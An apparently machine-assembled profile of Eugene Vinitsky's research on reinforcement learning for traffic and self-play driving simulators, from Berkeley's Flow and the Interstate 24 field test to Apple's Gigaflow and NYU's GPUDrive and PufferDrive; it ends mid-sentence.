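# The career and work of Eugene Vinitsky

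## How did Vinitsky come to study traffic at Berkeley, and what did the PhD produce?

Eugene Vinitsky is an assistant professor of civil and urban engineering at New York University (NYU), with an affiliation in computer science. Vinitsky trains groups of simulated agents, most of them drivers, by trial and error, and hopes complex, human-like behaviour will emerge from their interaction. This work grew out of a PhD on whether a few automated cars can ease congestion for everyone else on the road.

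Vinitsky first studied physics, earning a bachelor's degree from Caltech and a master's from the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to C2SMART's *Eugene Vinitsky*, a profile from a transportation research center at NYU. Vinitsky then did a PhD in mechanical engineering at Berkeley, focused on controls, the study of how to steer a physical system by measuring and adjusting it. TalkRL's *Eugene Vinitsky* (2021), a podcast episode page, lists Alexandre Bayen as the adviser. Bayen, a Berkeley engineering professor, coauthored every Vinitsky paper discussed below.

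Machine learning was new to Vinitsky. In Interconnects' 2025 conversation *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, the researcher Nathan Lambert remembers Vinitsky from their Berkeley years as someone who had already worked out how to enter AI from another field. Vinitsky replies, "I was also frantically trying to figure it out," attributing this to "a weird background." During the PhD, Vinitsky received a National Science Foundation graduate award, two Dwight David Eisenhower Transportation Fellowships and an outstanding-student award from ITS, Berkeley's transportation institute, and interned at Tesla and DeepMind.

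### How one car can calm a jam

Dense traffic can stop without any accident or obstacle. For example, a driver taps the brakes, and the driver behind, following closely and reacting late, brakes harder. The next driver brakes harder still, and some way back a car stops. The braking then travels backwards through the traffic as a stop-and-go wave.

Suppose that one car in the wave drives itself. Several times a second, a program reads the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and picks an acceleration. The rule it uses is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. A reward function scores each moment of driving. Reinforcement learning (RL) runs the car repeatedly in a simulator and adjusts the policy to raise the total score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2017), written for a meeting at Berkeley that year, Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues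 sketched a reward that deducts total fuel consumption and a weighted amount of travel time, and forbids collisions. Without the travel-time term, the car could save the most fuel by stopping.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an RL algorithm that recurs in Vinitsky's work. After each batch of simulated driving, it adjusts the policy to favor the actions that led to more reward. It keeps each adjustment small because a large one can ruin a policy that already works.

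With several self-driving cars on the road, the problem becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the best action for each car depends on what the others do, and the others are also learning. The cars may all run the same network, which roughly fits Vinitsky's definition of self-play in the Interconnects interview as any training in which an agent plays a copy of itself. People drive the remaining cars, and researchers call this mix of human-driven and self-driving cars mixed autonomy.

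On a single lane, one automated car can affect every car behind it, because none of them can go faster than it does. If it keeps a longer gap and a steady speed, the gap absorbs the stop of the car ahead, and the cars behind don't have to stop. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with real cars on a circular track in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. The drivers were told only to keep a safe distance. A wave appeared and was stable after about 90 seconds, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey that describes the experiment. One car then switched to automatic speed control, and the wave soon dissolved. When its driver took over again, the wave came back.

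That return is good evidence that the car was the cause. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), one of the controllers reduced speed variance by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. But the ring setup favors the method, because nobody can cut in front of the automated car and every other car is behind it. Engineers had also written those controllers by hand. At Berkeley, Vinitsky studied whether RL could find good driving strategies for roads where the right rule is much harder to write down.

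### Flow and the 2018 benchmarks

The research first required software. *Flow* (2018) presents an open-source Python library that connects SUMO, which simulates each car in a road network individually, to RLlib, which spreads RL training over many processors. A researcher lays out a road, chooses which cars or traffic lights the computer controls, and writes the reward. Flow then runs the training. Cathy Wu, Aboudy Kreidieh, Kanaad Parvate, Vinitsky and Bayen released the first version in 2017, and C2SMART lists Vinitsky among the primary developers.

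In early tests on a simulated ring road, simple neural networks steadied traffic over a range of densities. The best hand-designed controllers did very well under the conditions they were designed for but struggled elsewhere, according to Jang and colleagues. *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, from the same group (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), applied RL to a wider set of roads. Its method presented the cars to the network in a standard order, so the network did not have to relearn the same situation whenever two cars swapped places in the list. Vinitsky says this sharply reduced the simulated driving needed for training.

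Researchers still had no common yardstick. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, released a set of standard problems on which different groups could compare their methods. There were 11 tasks in four settings: a figure-eight road that stands in for an intersection, a grid of traffic lights, a highway on-ramp, and a bottleneck. The team ran four standard RL algorithms on them, PPO included. A poster of the work, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, gives average speeds for two of the settings:

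| Setting | Automated cars | All-human speed (m/s) | Best learned speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight | 1 of 14 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Figure eight | 7 of 14 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Figure eight | 14 of 14 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| On-ramp merge | 10% | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| On-ramp merge | 25% | 7.4 | 17.3 |
| On-ramp merge | 33% | 7.4 | 17.3 |

Every row beats human traffic, and one automated car in fourteen nearly doubles the speed on the figure eight. The rows below it are odd because a computer that controls all 14 cars does worse, although it could in principle match the one-car result by driving 13 of them the way the simulated humans drive. The algorithms were evidently getting stuck. Vinitsky (2019) said in *Autonomous vehicles for social good* that the team was "fairly certain" that none of its scores was the best possible, and that it suspected local minima, which are strategies that no small change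 improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

According to the same article, the automated cars learned to speed up as they approached the on-ramp, which opened larger gaps and let the cars behind brake gently. In all-human traffic, a driver who forces a way in makes the tightly packed cars behind brake hard.

### The Bay Bridge bottleneck

The bottleneck became its own line of research. West of its toll plaza, the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge narrows from 15 lanes to 8 and then to 5. As more cars arrive at such a bottleneck, more get through, until the inflow passes a critical value and the outflow suddenly falls. Traffic engineers call this capacity drop. The usual remedy is ramp metering, in which traffic lights hold cars back to keep the inflow below that value.

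In 2018 Vinitsky, Parvate, Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen proposed using automated cars to meter traffic. They called the idea Lagrangian control, after the term in fluid mechanics for following moving particles instead of watching a fixed point. Their simulated bridge narrowed from four lanes to two and then to one, and a single computer controlled the automated cars. Vinitsky reports that automating 10% of the traffic was enough to improve the outflow, and reports a 35% gain over all-human traffic on the benchmark version of this road. Human drivers entered the first merge at an unrestricted rate and jammed the second. The automated cars held back the flow toward the second merge, then accelerated to help the cars behind them merge smoothly.

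In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yan, Kreidieh, Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the 2018 controller acted only on chosen segments of the road, which nudged it toward imitating a ramp meter. Their more general method did better than the 2018 controller at inflows up to 2,200 vehicles an hour, worse from 2,300 up, and about the same on average. Efficiency could also conflict with fairness. According to the 2019 article, fully blocking one lane improves the outflow considerably but disadvantages the drivers in that lane.

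In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) removed the central computer because none directs the cars on a real bridge. Each automated car chose its own acceleration, and in the strictest version it relied only on its own sensors. The cars did not communicate, but they all ran the same neural network. Between 20 and 200 of them were on the road, depending on the share of automated traffic. This setup made learning harder because a car's effect on the outflow shows up many seconds after it acts, and because every car affects the outflow, so it is difficult to tell whose action improved it.

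Throughput still rose, by 20% when 5% of the cars were automated and by 33% when 40% were. The comparisons are more telling than the percentages. One baseline was ALINEA, an established rule for metering lights, which the team adapted to adjust the permitted inflow *q* at regular intervals:

*q*(next) = *q*(now) + *K* × (*n*crit − *n*)

Here *n* is the recent average number of cars in the bottleneck, *n*crit is the number the bottleneck handles best, and *K* sets how strongly the rule reacts. When *n* exceeds *n*crit, the rule reduces the inflow. The learned policy performed as well as this traffic light without new roadside equipment.

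The second baseline applied the same rule through automated cars, each of which waited at the entrance for a computed time. It did much worse, partly because a waiting time tuned for one share of automated traffic is wrong for another. If a fraction *p* of the traffic is automated, an average of 1/*p* − 1 human drivers follow each automated car into the bottleneck, which is 19 at 5% but only one or two at 40%. The learned policy held up when the share changed. All these figures depend on Vinitsky and colleagues having disabled lane changing for every vehicle, which raises throughput, and a real bridge would need new lane markings to enforce it.

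### A surprise about PPO

The decentralized bottleneck cars had learned with an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Stored experience goes stale when several agents learn at once, because it records how the others behaved before they changed. Multi-agent researchers still favoured such algorithms because they believed that PPO, which learns only from fresh data, needed far more simulated experience to perform as well. Chao Yu, Akash Velu, Vinitsky and colleagues tested that belief in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, which they first circulated in 2021 and presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. They ran a multi-agent variant of PPO on three common testbeds: simple particle worlds, team combat in the video game StarCraft, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but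 their own. As Vinitsky summarizes the result, PPO was competitive in score, in the experience it needed and in running time, on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. It needed little tuning and no game-specific changes. The finding covers cooperative games, where all the agents want the same outcome, and for those games it removed the main reason to avoid PPO, the simpler algorithm.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

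A policy that works in a simulator can fail on the road, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Vinitsky's first attempts to solve this problem were small-scale. In 2019 Kathy Jang, Vinitsky and others trained a policy to lead a line of vehicles through a roundabout and then ran it in a miniature city. They added random noise to the policy's observations and actions during training, and according to Vinitsky the policy transferred with no loss.

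Vinitsky's work then moved to the highway through CIRCLES, short for Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (a CAV is a connected and automated vehicle). Its members were Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden, and they worked with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. C2SMART describes Vinitsky as responsible for the consortium's RL algorithms and simulators. The project was a team effort, and on the main technical paper Jang and Nathan Lichtlé share first authorship, while Vinitsky and Adit Shah share second.

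Simulating a whole highway is slow and takes careful calibration, so the team built a simpler simulator around recordings of real drives. An instrumented car drove a 14.5-kilometer stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville and recorded its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of those recordings. An automated car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the automated car. The team tuned the human drivers' car-following formula to amplify waves as real drivers do, then trained the automated car with PPO. In an early trial, four cars ran such a controller on the highway. Jang and colleagues estimated that the controller saved about 11% of energy in simulation, and found little difference between the cars' simulated and real behaviour.

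Most of the difficulty lay in the reward. The first version penalized only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration. The policy that came out of it crashed the simulated car, which spared it further penalties, or dropped far behind the leader. A second version added a penalty for leaving a permitted range of gaps. The crashes continued, and where the automated car did save fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third version charged the car for the fuel of the entire line, itself and the 24 drivers behind it. The crashes stopped and the line's fuel economy rose by 20%, though the car now hung back as far as the rules allowed. A small penalty on the gap fixed that. The reward for the cars that drove in the final test was:

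*r* = 1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*target)² − *c*₃ × (average fuel use of the line) − *c*₄ × (1 if the gap is out of range, otherwise 0)

The second term discourages harsh acceleration *a*, and the third keeps the speed *v* near a recommended one. The Speed Planner, a program on a central server, produced that recommendation from live traffic data about three minutes old.

The team could control acceleration directly on only a few vehicles. To reach a hundred, they instead used the network to set the speed and following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) of the ordinary adaptive cruise control. The network no longer received the distance to the car ahead, which the factory system handled. The team also used two networks and switched between them at 60 miles an hour, because the one that smoothed jams best slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter. In a simulated replay of congestion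 on Interstate 24, with 4% of the cars automated, the combination raised fuel economy by 9.1%.

The test ran from November 14 to 18, 2022. The consortium trained 170 drivers, who steered while the software managed speed, and up to 100 cars were on the road at once during the morning rush. The cars running the RL controller were Nissan Rogues, although *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes a mixed fleet of 100 and Jang and colleagues mention Toyotas with a different controller. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans used their factory cruise control while five tried the new one. Bad weather kept the fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the RL controller on Wednesday, when the Speed Planner's server went down for about ten minutes, and again on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when 100 cars ran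 it with no reported faults.

Along 4.2 miles of the route, 276 cameras on poles filmed all the traffic and yielded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. The team used energy models to estimate every vehicle's fuel use from these tracks, then sorted the vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active automated car. Vehicles close behind one varied less in speed and burned less fuel. On Friday, in the slower traffic, a statistical measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.23 within 300 meters of an automated car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 meters.

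That pattern is what wave-smoothing should produce, but it does not show how much fuel the experiment saved. Jang and colleagues stress that they had no record of the same mornings without the automated cars, and that traffic varies too much from day to day to use one morning as a substitute for another. They do compare Friday with Tuesday, when the fleet stayed parked, and find the stop-and-go pattern weaker on Friday. But the bad weather was on Tuesday, and the schedule lists eight experimental cars for that day too. The comparison by distance also has a weakness, because the fuel figure is a rate over time and average speed was lower close behind the automated cars as well. A slower car can burn less each second but take longer to cover each mile. The 9% gain that Jang and colleagues cite in their conclusion comes from the simulator, and they call their reading of the highway data preliminary.

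### The thesis

Vinitsky had finished the PhD a few months earlier, in the summer of 2022. Koushil Sreenath chaired the committee, and Bayen, Mark Mueller and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel were its other members. In the thesis, *From sim-to-real*, Vinitsky (2022) observes that many cars already on sale keep their distance and lane automatically, so new control software alone could raise the throughput and energy efficiency of highways. Vinitsky still considered it an open problem how best to design cooperative strategies for such cars when each decides for itself, even at the share of automated cars then on the road. As the title suggests, the approach was to learn the controllers in simulation and then deploy them on real vehicles.

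The Berkeley papers fit that argument closely because they use ordinary sensors, factory cruise control and cars that do not communicate with each other. The Tennessee test departed from it in one respect, because its cars took their target speeds from a central server. The failures on Wednesday and Thursday were in that server.

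## What did Vinitsky work on at Tesla, DeepMind, Meta and Apple?

Vinitsky interned with Tesla's Autopilot group, which develops driver-assistance software, and with DeepMind's multi-agent team. Both internships took place before August 18, 2021, when TalkRL published an episode page that mentions them in the past tense. Vinitsky's publication list includes no paper from the Tesla internship. Vinitsky was also a visiting researcher in reinforcement learning at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. That post probably overlapped with the PhD, because a biography on C2SMARTER, an NYU site, lists it as current and describes the Berkeley research in the present tense.

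The sources differ on when Vinitsky was at Apple. C2SMART reports that Vinitsky became a research scientist in Apple's Special Projects Group after the PhD. A first-person biography on NYU's robotics site lists Apple among the places where Vinitsky spent time during the PhD. Neither gives dates. Vinitsky finished the PhD in the summer of 2022, and Vinitsky's homepage dates the NYU appointment to 2023, so there was time for a job in between. The accounts could both be true if Vinitsky first went to Apple as a student and then returned or stayed on.

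### Learning what the group punishes

At DeepMind, Vinitsky worked on free-riding. When farmers share an irrigation ditch, for example, they all benefit if somebody clears it, but each would rather leave the digging to the others. AI agents can learn to share this kind of work if one central program trains them all, but they have more trouble when they learn separately. Vinitsky points out that human societies handle this problem well, through norms and conventions that discourage free-riding.

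Vinitsky, Raphael Köster, Joel Leibo and three others tried to give simulated agents a similar ability in a paper on learning social norms from public sanctions, meaning punishments the whole group can see. They treated a norm as a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, so each public punishment is an example of what the group disapproves of. According to Vinitsky, agents built this way quickly settled on shared norms, penalized free-riders and reached coordinated equilibria. In a coordinated equilibrium, everyone follows the same convention and nobody gains by abandoning it alone, as when all drivers keep to the same side of the road.

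### Nocturne and the partly hidden road

Vinitsky's next simulator was for studying how drivers coordinate when they cannot see everything. If a car in the next lane stops for no visible reason, a careful driver slows down too, guessing that the car is hiding a pedestrian its driver can see. Psychologists call inferring what someone else sees and intends theory of mind, and a simulated driver that knows the position of every object does not have to do it.

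Vinitsky built Nocturne, a two-dimensional driving simulator released in 2022, with Nathan Lichtlé, Xiaomeng Yang, Brandon Amos and Jakob Foerster. It draws on recorded driving and shows each agent only the objects in its view. The agent receives these objects as a list of numbers rather than an image, so researchers can study inference without the computation that computer vision requires, and the simulator runs at more than 2,000 steps a second.

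The team tested agents trained by RL and agents trained by imitation learning, which copies recorded human behaviour. Vinitsky described them as "nowhere near human-level performance," so Nocturne gave researchers a hard, unsolved test. It also used recordings for the surrounding traffic, and a recorded driver cannot react when the learning agent does something the original driver did not. At Apple, Vinitsky and colleagues did not use such recordings.

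### Gigaflow: a city of copies

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated driver without any human driving data. Vinitsky is one of seven joint first authors, and all twelve authors list Apple as their affiliation. In the Interconnects interview, Vinitsky says that about eight people on Vladlen Koltun's team worked on the project for about a year and a half. They presented the result in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

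Self-play had already produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and chess. Winning defines good play in those games, so a program that keeps beating copies of itself is improving, but driving has no equivalent measure. The finished driver must also share the road with people, whom nobody can simulate well enough to train against, and a network trained only with copies of itself may have learned habits that work only with those copies. Vinitsky calls this an open challenge and thinks the Apple work may be the first to overcome it.

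The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with up to 150 road users in each. The roads came from eight synthetic maps belonging to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team stretched, skewed and flipped them into 128 variants. Each agent started at a random spot and had to reach a random destination, sometimes through intermediate points. Nobody scripted any situations. Vinitsky recalls that for the first ten hours or so the cars smashed into each other and drove off the road. The crashes turned out to be useful because the crashed cars blocked the road and the others learned to drive around them.

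Every road user, from pedestrian to truck, ran the same neural network. The network received the road user's own speed and position, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of up to 20 neighbors, but no information about where those neighbors were going. It then output one of twelve combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

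The copies behaved differently because they had different rewards. Each agent earned points for reaching its goals and lost them for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, driving out of line with the lane, reversing and running red lights. At the start of each episode the simulator drew most of the weights on these terms at random and told each agent only its own. Reaching a goal was worth 1 point. A collision cost:

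*penalty* = *α* + 0.1 × *v*

Here *v* is the agent's speed in meters per second and *α* is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 meters per second, an agent with *α* = 0 loses 1 point in a crash and an agent with *α* = 3 loses 4. Even an agent with *α* = 0 has another reason to avoid crashing, because a wrecked car never reaches its next goal.

Some agents therefore drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so each had to be ready for all of these behaviors. The team made the traffic harder to predict by occasionally blinding up to 5% of the agents to other vehicles and making up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, the team could choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

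### What the scale bought

The learning algorithm was a version of PPO, the same simple method that Vinitsky had helped to test on cooperative games. Most driving is uneventful and teaches a network very little, so the team added a filter. For every action, PPO estimates an advantage *A*, which is how much better or worse things went than a second network had predicted. The filter discarded any action for which:

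|*A*| < 0.01 × *A*max

*A*max is a running average of the largest advantages in recent batches. About 80% of the experience failed this test. Discarding it more than doubled training speed and, in shorter trial runs, also produced better drivers.

Gigaflow simulated 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs. A full training run took under ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometers, so the full run cost less than $8,000.

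One of their diagnostic tests shows why they needed so much driving. An obstacle closed all but one lane of a highway, so every car had to merge. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the farthest lane got through some of the time. After 100 billion, all the cars got through without incident. The full run lasted a trillion steps.

The team then tested the network on three public benchmarks without further training:

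| Benchmark | Test | Previous best | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of several minutes with staged hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded city driving | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings | 94.3 | 99.16 |

It is impressive that a single network beat all three earlier records, because each belonged to a system trained or designed for that one benchmark. But the three results are not equally strong evidence. Gigaflow had some advantage on CARLA because it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. Waymax has no official overall score, so the Apple team made one by multiplying progress by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. Gigaflow also did better on the separate measures, colliding in 0.43% of the Waymax scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best earlier system, an imitation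 learner.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also describe the recorded scenes as tests among human drivers, which is only partly right. The recordings supplied the starting positions, but in both nuPlan and Waymax a standard car-following formula controlled the other cars after that. The network had never trained with that formula, so these tests do show that it can drive among cars whose behavior is new to it. They are weaker evidence of how it would drive among people, who bluff, wave each other through and get impatient. Vinitsky similarly concedes in the interview that simulation offers only limited ways to measure human-level driving.

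The best-known figure in the paper, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a different test with no outside traffic. The team filled a simulated city with copies of the network, 50 to a world, all set to drive safely. It also removed the random disturbances used in training, let the agents make decisions more often and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to its driver. An agent then covered more than 3 million kilometers on average before it hit something or left the road. The paper gives a US average of about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. The two numbers are hard to compare because the agents, unlike human drivers, shared the road only with careful copies of themselves.

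Gigaflow was also tested on Waymo's simulated-agents challenge, which scores how well simulated road users reproduce what real ones did over the next eight seconds. It scored 0.62, ahead of several systems trained on human data and behind the best of them at 0.66. The range of scores is narrow, since leaving every road user parked scores 0.50 and replaying the real recordings scores 0.72. Gigaflow did well at staying on the road and avoiding collisions, but poorly at matching human speeds. The Gigaflow team suggested adding some human data to self-play, which Vinitsky and others later did with 30 minutes of demonstrations in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

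All of this happened in simulation. The network received the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, with some noise and some information missing, rather than working them out from simulated cameras or other sensors. A real car would need a perception system to find those positions. The paper reports no road test, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that claims about the physical world must wait until somebody transfers such a policy to it.

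### Two tests from 2026

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a group in Estonia, have started on that problem in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They want to put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu, and they trained two networks on a detailed map of the city, using Gigaflow's general approach and PufferDrive, a simulator from Vinitsky's NYU lab. Their best scores on CARLA's three sets of routes were 30, 27 and 23, compared with Gigaflow's 93, 99 and 92. They came closer on Waymax, with 96.35 against Gigaflow's 99.16.

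The low scores do not show that the Apple result was wrong, because this was not a replication. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving instead of 9,500, and had never seen a CARLA map.

The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers chose not to penalize driving past either, and the cars ignored both. The researchers watched 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to, and in 14% the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Vinitsky said in the Interconnects interview that stop signs are a human concept and that designers have to encode such laws. The main text of the Apple paper lists a penalty for running stop signs in Gigaflow, but its appendix mentions only red lights. Gigaflow ran almost no stop signs on CARLA, so its training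 probably did penalize running them in some way.

Even an explicit penalty can fail to stop cars from running red lights. The Tartu simulator punished cars for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. One of the networks learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Gigaflow had a very similar penalty, and its cars rarely ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues note this difference but do not explain it.

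Their finding about cooperation is most relevant to Apple's 17.5-year figure. They set up 63 encounters in which two copies of the network, one on a main road and one on a side road, would collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, although the other car was the one facing a stop line. Two copies can resolve this, but a human on the side road would be waiting for the main-road car to pass. On CARLA, the network sometimes pulled out to overtake with another car coming toward it, and both cars braked and stayed there, neither giving way. The Apple team included blinded and erratic drivers in training to keep the network from relying on other drivers to behave as it does, and Gigaflow's benchmark scores suggest that this helped. A test in which every driver is a copy cannot measure how much of that reliance remains.

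The other test concerns whether self-play is needed at all. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a driver that also learned through PPO. Its training worlds began as recorded nuPlan scenes, and the surrounding cars followed either the recordings or a formula. In a self-play version, the network also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the best self-play version scored 93.11 and the ordinary one 93.01. Three other self-play versions, with various disturbances added during training, did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The self-play versions ran a quarter as many worlds at once and trained for twice as many updates, so the comparison was not exact.

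The Xiaomi team attributes the tiny difference to the benchmark, because nuPlan's cars follow a formula and a driver gains little there from having learned to negotiate. If that is right, Gigaflow's nuPlan score is also weak evidence for self-play. Xiaomi's ordinary driver scored 94.25 on the same scenes where Gigaflow scored 93.8. But Xiaomi's driver had trained on nuPlan scenes and Gigaflow had not, so the Apple result is still better evidence that a driver can cope with unfamiliar roads.

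The Xiaomi team still chose self-play for real traffic, reasoning that the network would have more natural interactions to learn from if it also controlled the other cars. The team trained that version on its own driving logs and put it in a small fleet, where the vehicles' detection and mapping systems supplied the positions that a simulator would otherwise provide. The team reports that the system drove a car along a crowded city street, but gives no distance driven or accident rate.

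## What has Vinitsky's Emerge Lab built at NYU?

Vinitsky has been at Tandon, NYU's engineering school, since September 2024, according to C2SMART's *NYU MS Program Deep Dive*. Older biographies on Vinitsky's homepage and from C2SMARTER list Vinitsky as "incoming" for 2023, but the homepage is unreliable on the date because it kept that wording while advertising for students to start in fall 2025. The group may still have formed before September 2024, because the web page for a paper that Vinitsky and the PhD student Daphne Cornelisse circulated in March 2024 lists both at NYU. Vinitsky also belongs to C2SMARTER, NYU's transportation research center, which is funded by the US Department of Transportation. Vinitsky teaches courses on deep learning and on reinforcement learning and control.

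In March 2025 Vinitsky announced that he had joined an unnamed AI start-up that works on decisions in healthcare, supply chains and defense. The company does not appear in his NYU biographies, and it is unclear whether he still works there.

The Emerge Lab's stated mission is to make it easier to develop capable and safe multi-agent systems. Its working principle, according to its page on NYU's robotics site, is that "the fastest way to understand something is to start building." Its current projects include realistic models of how people react to others and open-source planning software for a self-driving car. In September 2025, the lab listed two PhD students, Cornelisse and Aditya Makkar; two master's students, Sam Kazemkhani and Aarav Pandya; and an undergraduate, Alex Tang.

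### Conventions that only copies understand

Much of the lab's driving research concerns one weakness of self-play, which is that networks trained with copies of themselves can learn conventions that people don't follow. Suppose two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles that is wide enough for only one. Either can go first, as long as both follow the same rule. Two copies of a network might learn that the faster car goes first, and never crash. But a person who reached the gap first would expect to go first, and could drive into the path of a faster car whose network had learned that the slower car stops.

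Rewarding agents for arriving without a collision doesn't determine which of these conventions they learn, because either one earns the full reward when all the drivers share it. The Tartu cars that gave way on the main road had learned a convention of this kind. Gigaflow's designers tried to keep their network from depending on such conventions by training it among many driving styles. The Emerge Lab instead adds a little human driving to show the agents which convention people use.

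Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO) in 2024 in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They first fitted a policy to 30 minutes of imperfect human driving. They then trained agents through self-play in Nocturne, with up to 50 agents in a scene, and gave each agent a small penalty for departing from the human policy. The reward was 1 point for reaching a target position.

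The resulting agents reached their goals 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time and left the road 3.5% of the time. They performed about as well as agents from plain self-play and drove more like people. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, the HR-PPO agents did 20% to 40% better than plain PPO agents in the scenes with the most interaction. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes to find out why. The plain agents zigzagged along highways and failed to wait for other cars, while the HR-PPO agents kept more distance and behaved more like the recorded drivers.

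A 3% collision rate is still far too high for a driver, but flaws in the test caused part of it. About 35% of the failures Cornelisse and Vinitsky examined involved unreachable targets or errors in the recordings. Another 35% were real failures to anticipate the recorded drivers, and roughly 25% came from sharp turns.

### Faster simulators and more reliable drivers

The next obstacle was Nocturne's speed of a little over 2,000 steps a second. At that rate, the 20 billion steps in one of the lab's later training runs would take almost four months. In 2024 Kazemkhani, Pandya, Cornelisse, Brennan Shacklett and Vinitsky released GPUDrive, which simulates many scenes at once on a graphics processor. The paper's title gives its speed as a million frames per second. The simulator includes 160,147 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings from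 the self-driving company Waymo.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses GPUDrive to address the reliability of simulated drivers rather than human conventions. Engineers test self-driving software against simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers crash by mistake, engineers cannot easily tell whether their own software caused the accident. The best imitation learners in Waymo's 2024 simulation challenge collided in 5% to 6% of scenes and left the road in 6% to 12%.

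The team trained a small network, with about 50,000 parameters, through PPO self-play on 10,000 scenes. Each agent saw only what was within 50 meters and had no memory. It earned 1 point for reaching the recorded road user's final position and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. After a day of training on one GPU, the agents reached 99.81% of their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%.

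Those numbers show that self-play can produce dependable simulated drivers on modest hardware. They are little evidence of how well those drivers would handle traffic with people, because copies of the network controlled the other moving cars and the reward did not favor human habits. The comparison with imitation learners is also inexact, since those models were built to reproduce recorded movements rather than to reach a known destination. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents in this setup have a reason to speed toward their goals, and that each one disappears on arrival, which leaves the road emptier and easier for the rest.

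The simulator PufferDrive, which Cornelisse, Vinitsky and eight others released in 2025, made it practical to train agents on many more steps. It reaches 390,000 steps a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. The GPUDrive agents had trained on 2 billion steps in 24 hours, or about 23,000 a second including learning time. The lab's 2026 agents trained on 20 billion steps in 15 hours, or about 370,000 a second. The hardware and networks differed, so the simulator does not account for the whole gain.

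### Spiced self-play

With that speed, the lab returned to human regularization. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call their method spiced self-play because it adds a small amount of human data to self-play. Vinitsky is the last of the seven authors. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in October.

The first step is imitation learning. The researchers took 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in all, of people driving Waymo's cars by hand. They compared each car's positions a tenth of a second apart to calculate how far it had moved forward and sideways and how much it had turned. They then trained a network, called the anchor, to predict those movements from what the driver could see. The anchor drove poorly, reaching its goal without colliding or going off the road in only 37% of scenes when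 placed among replayed human traffic.

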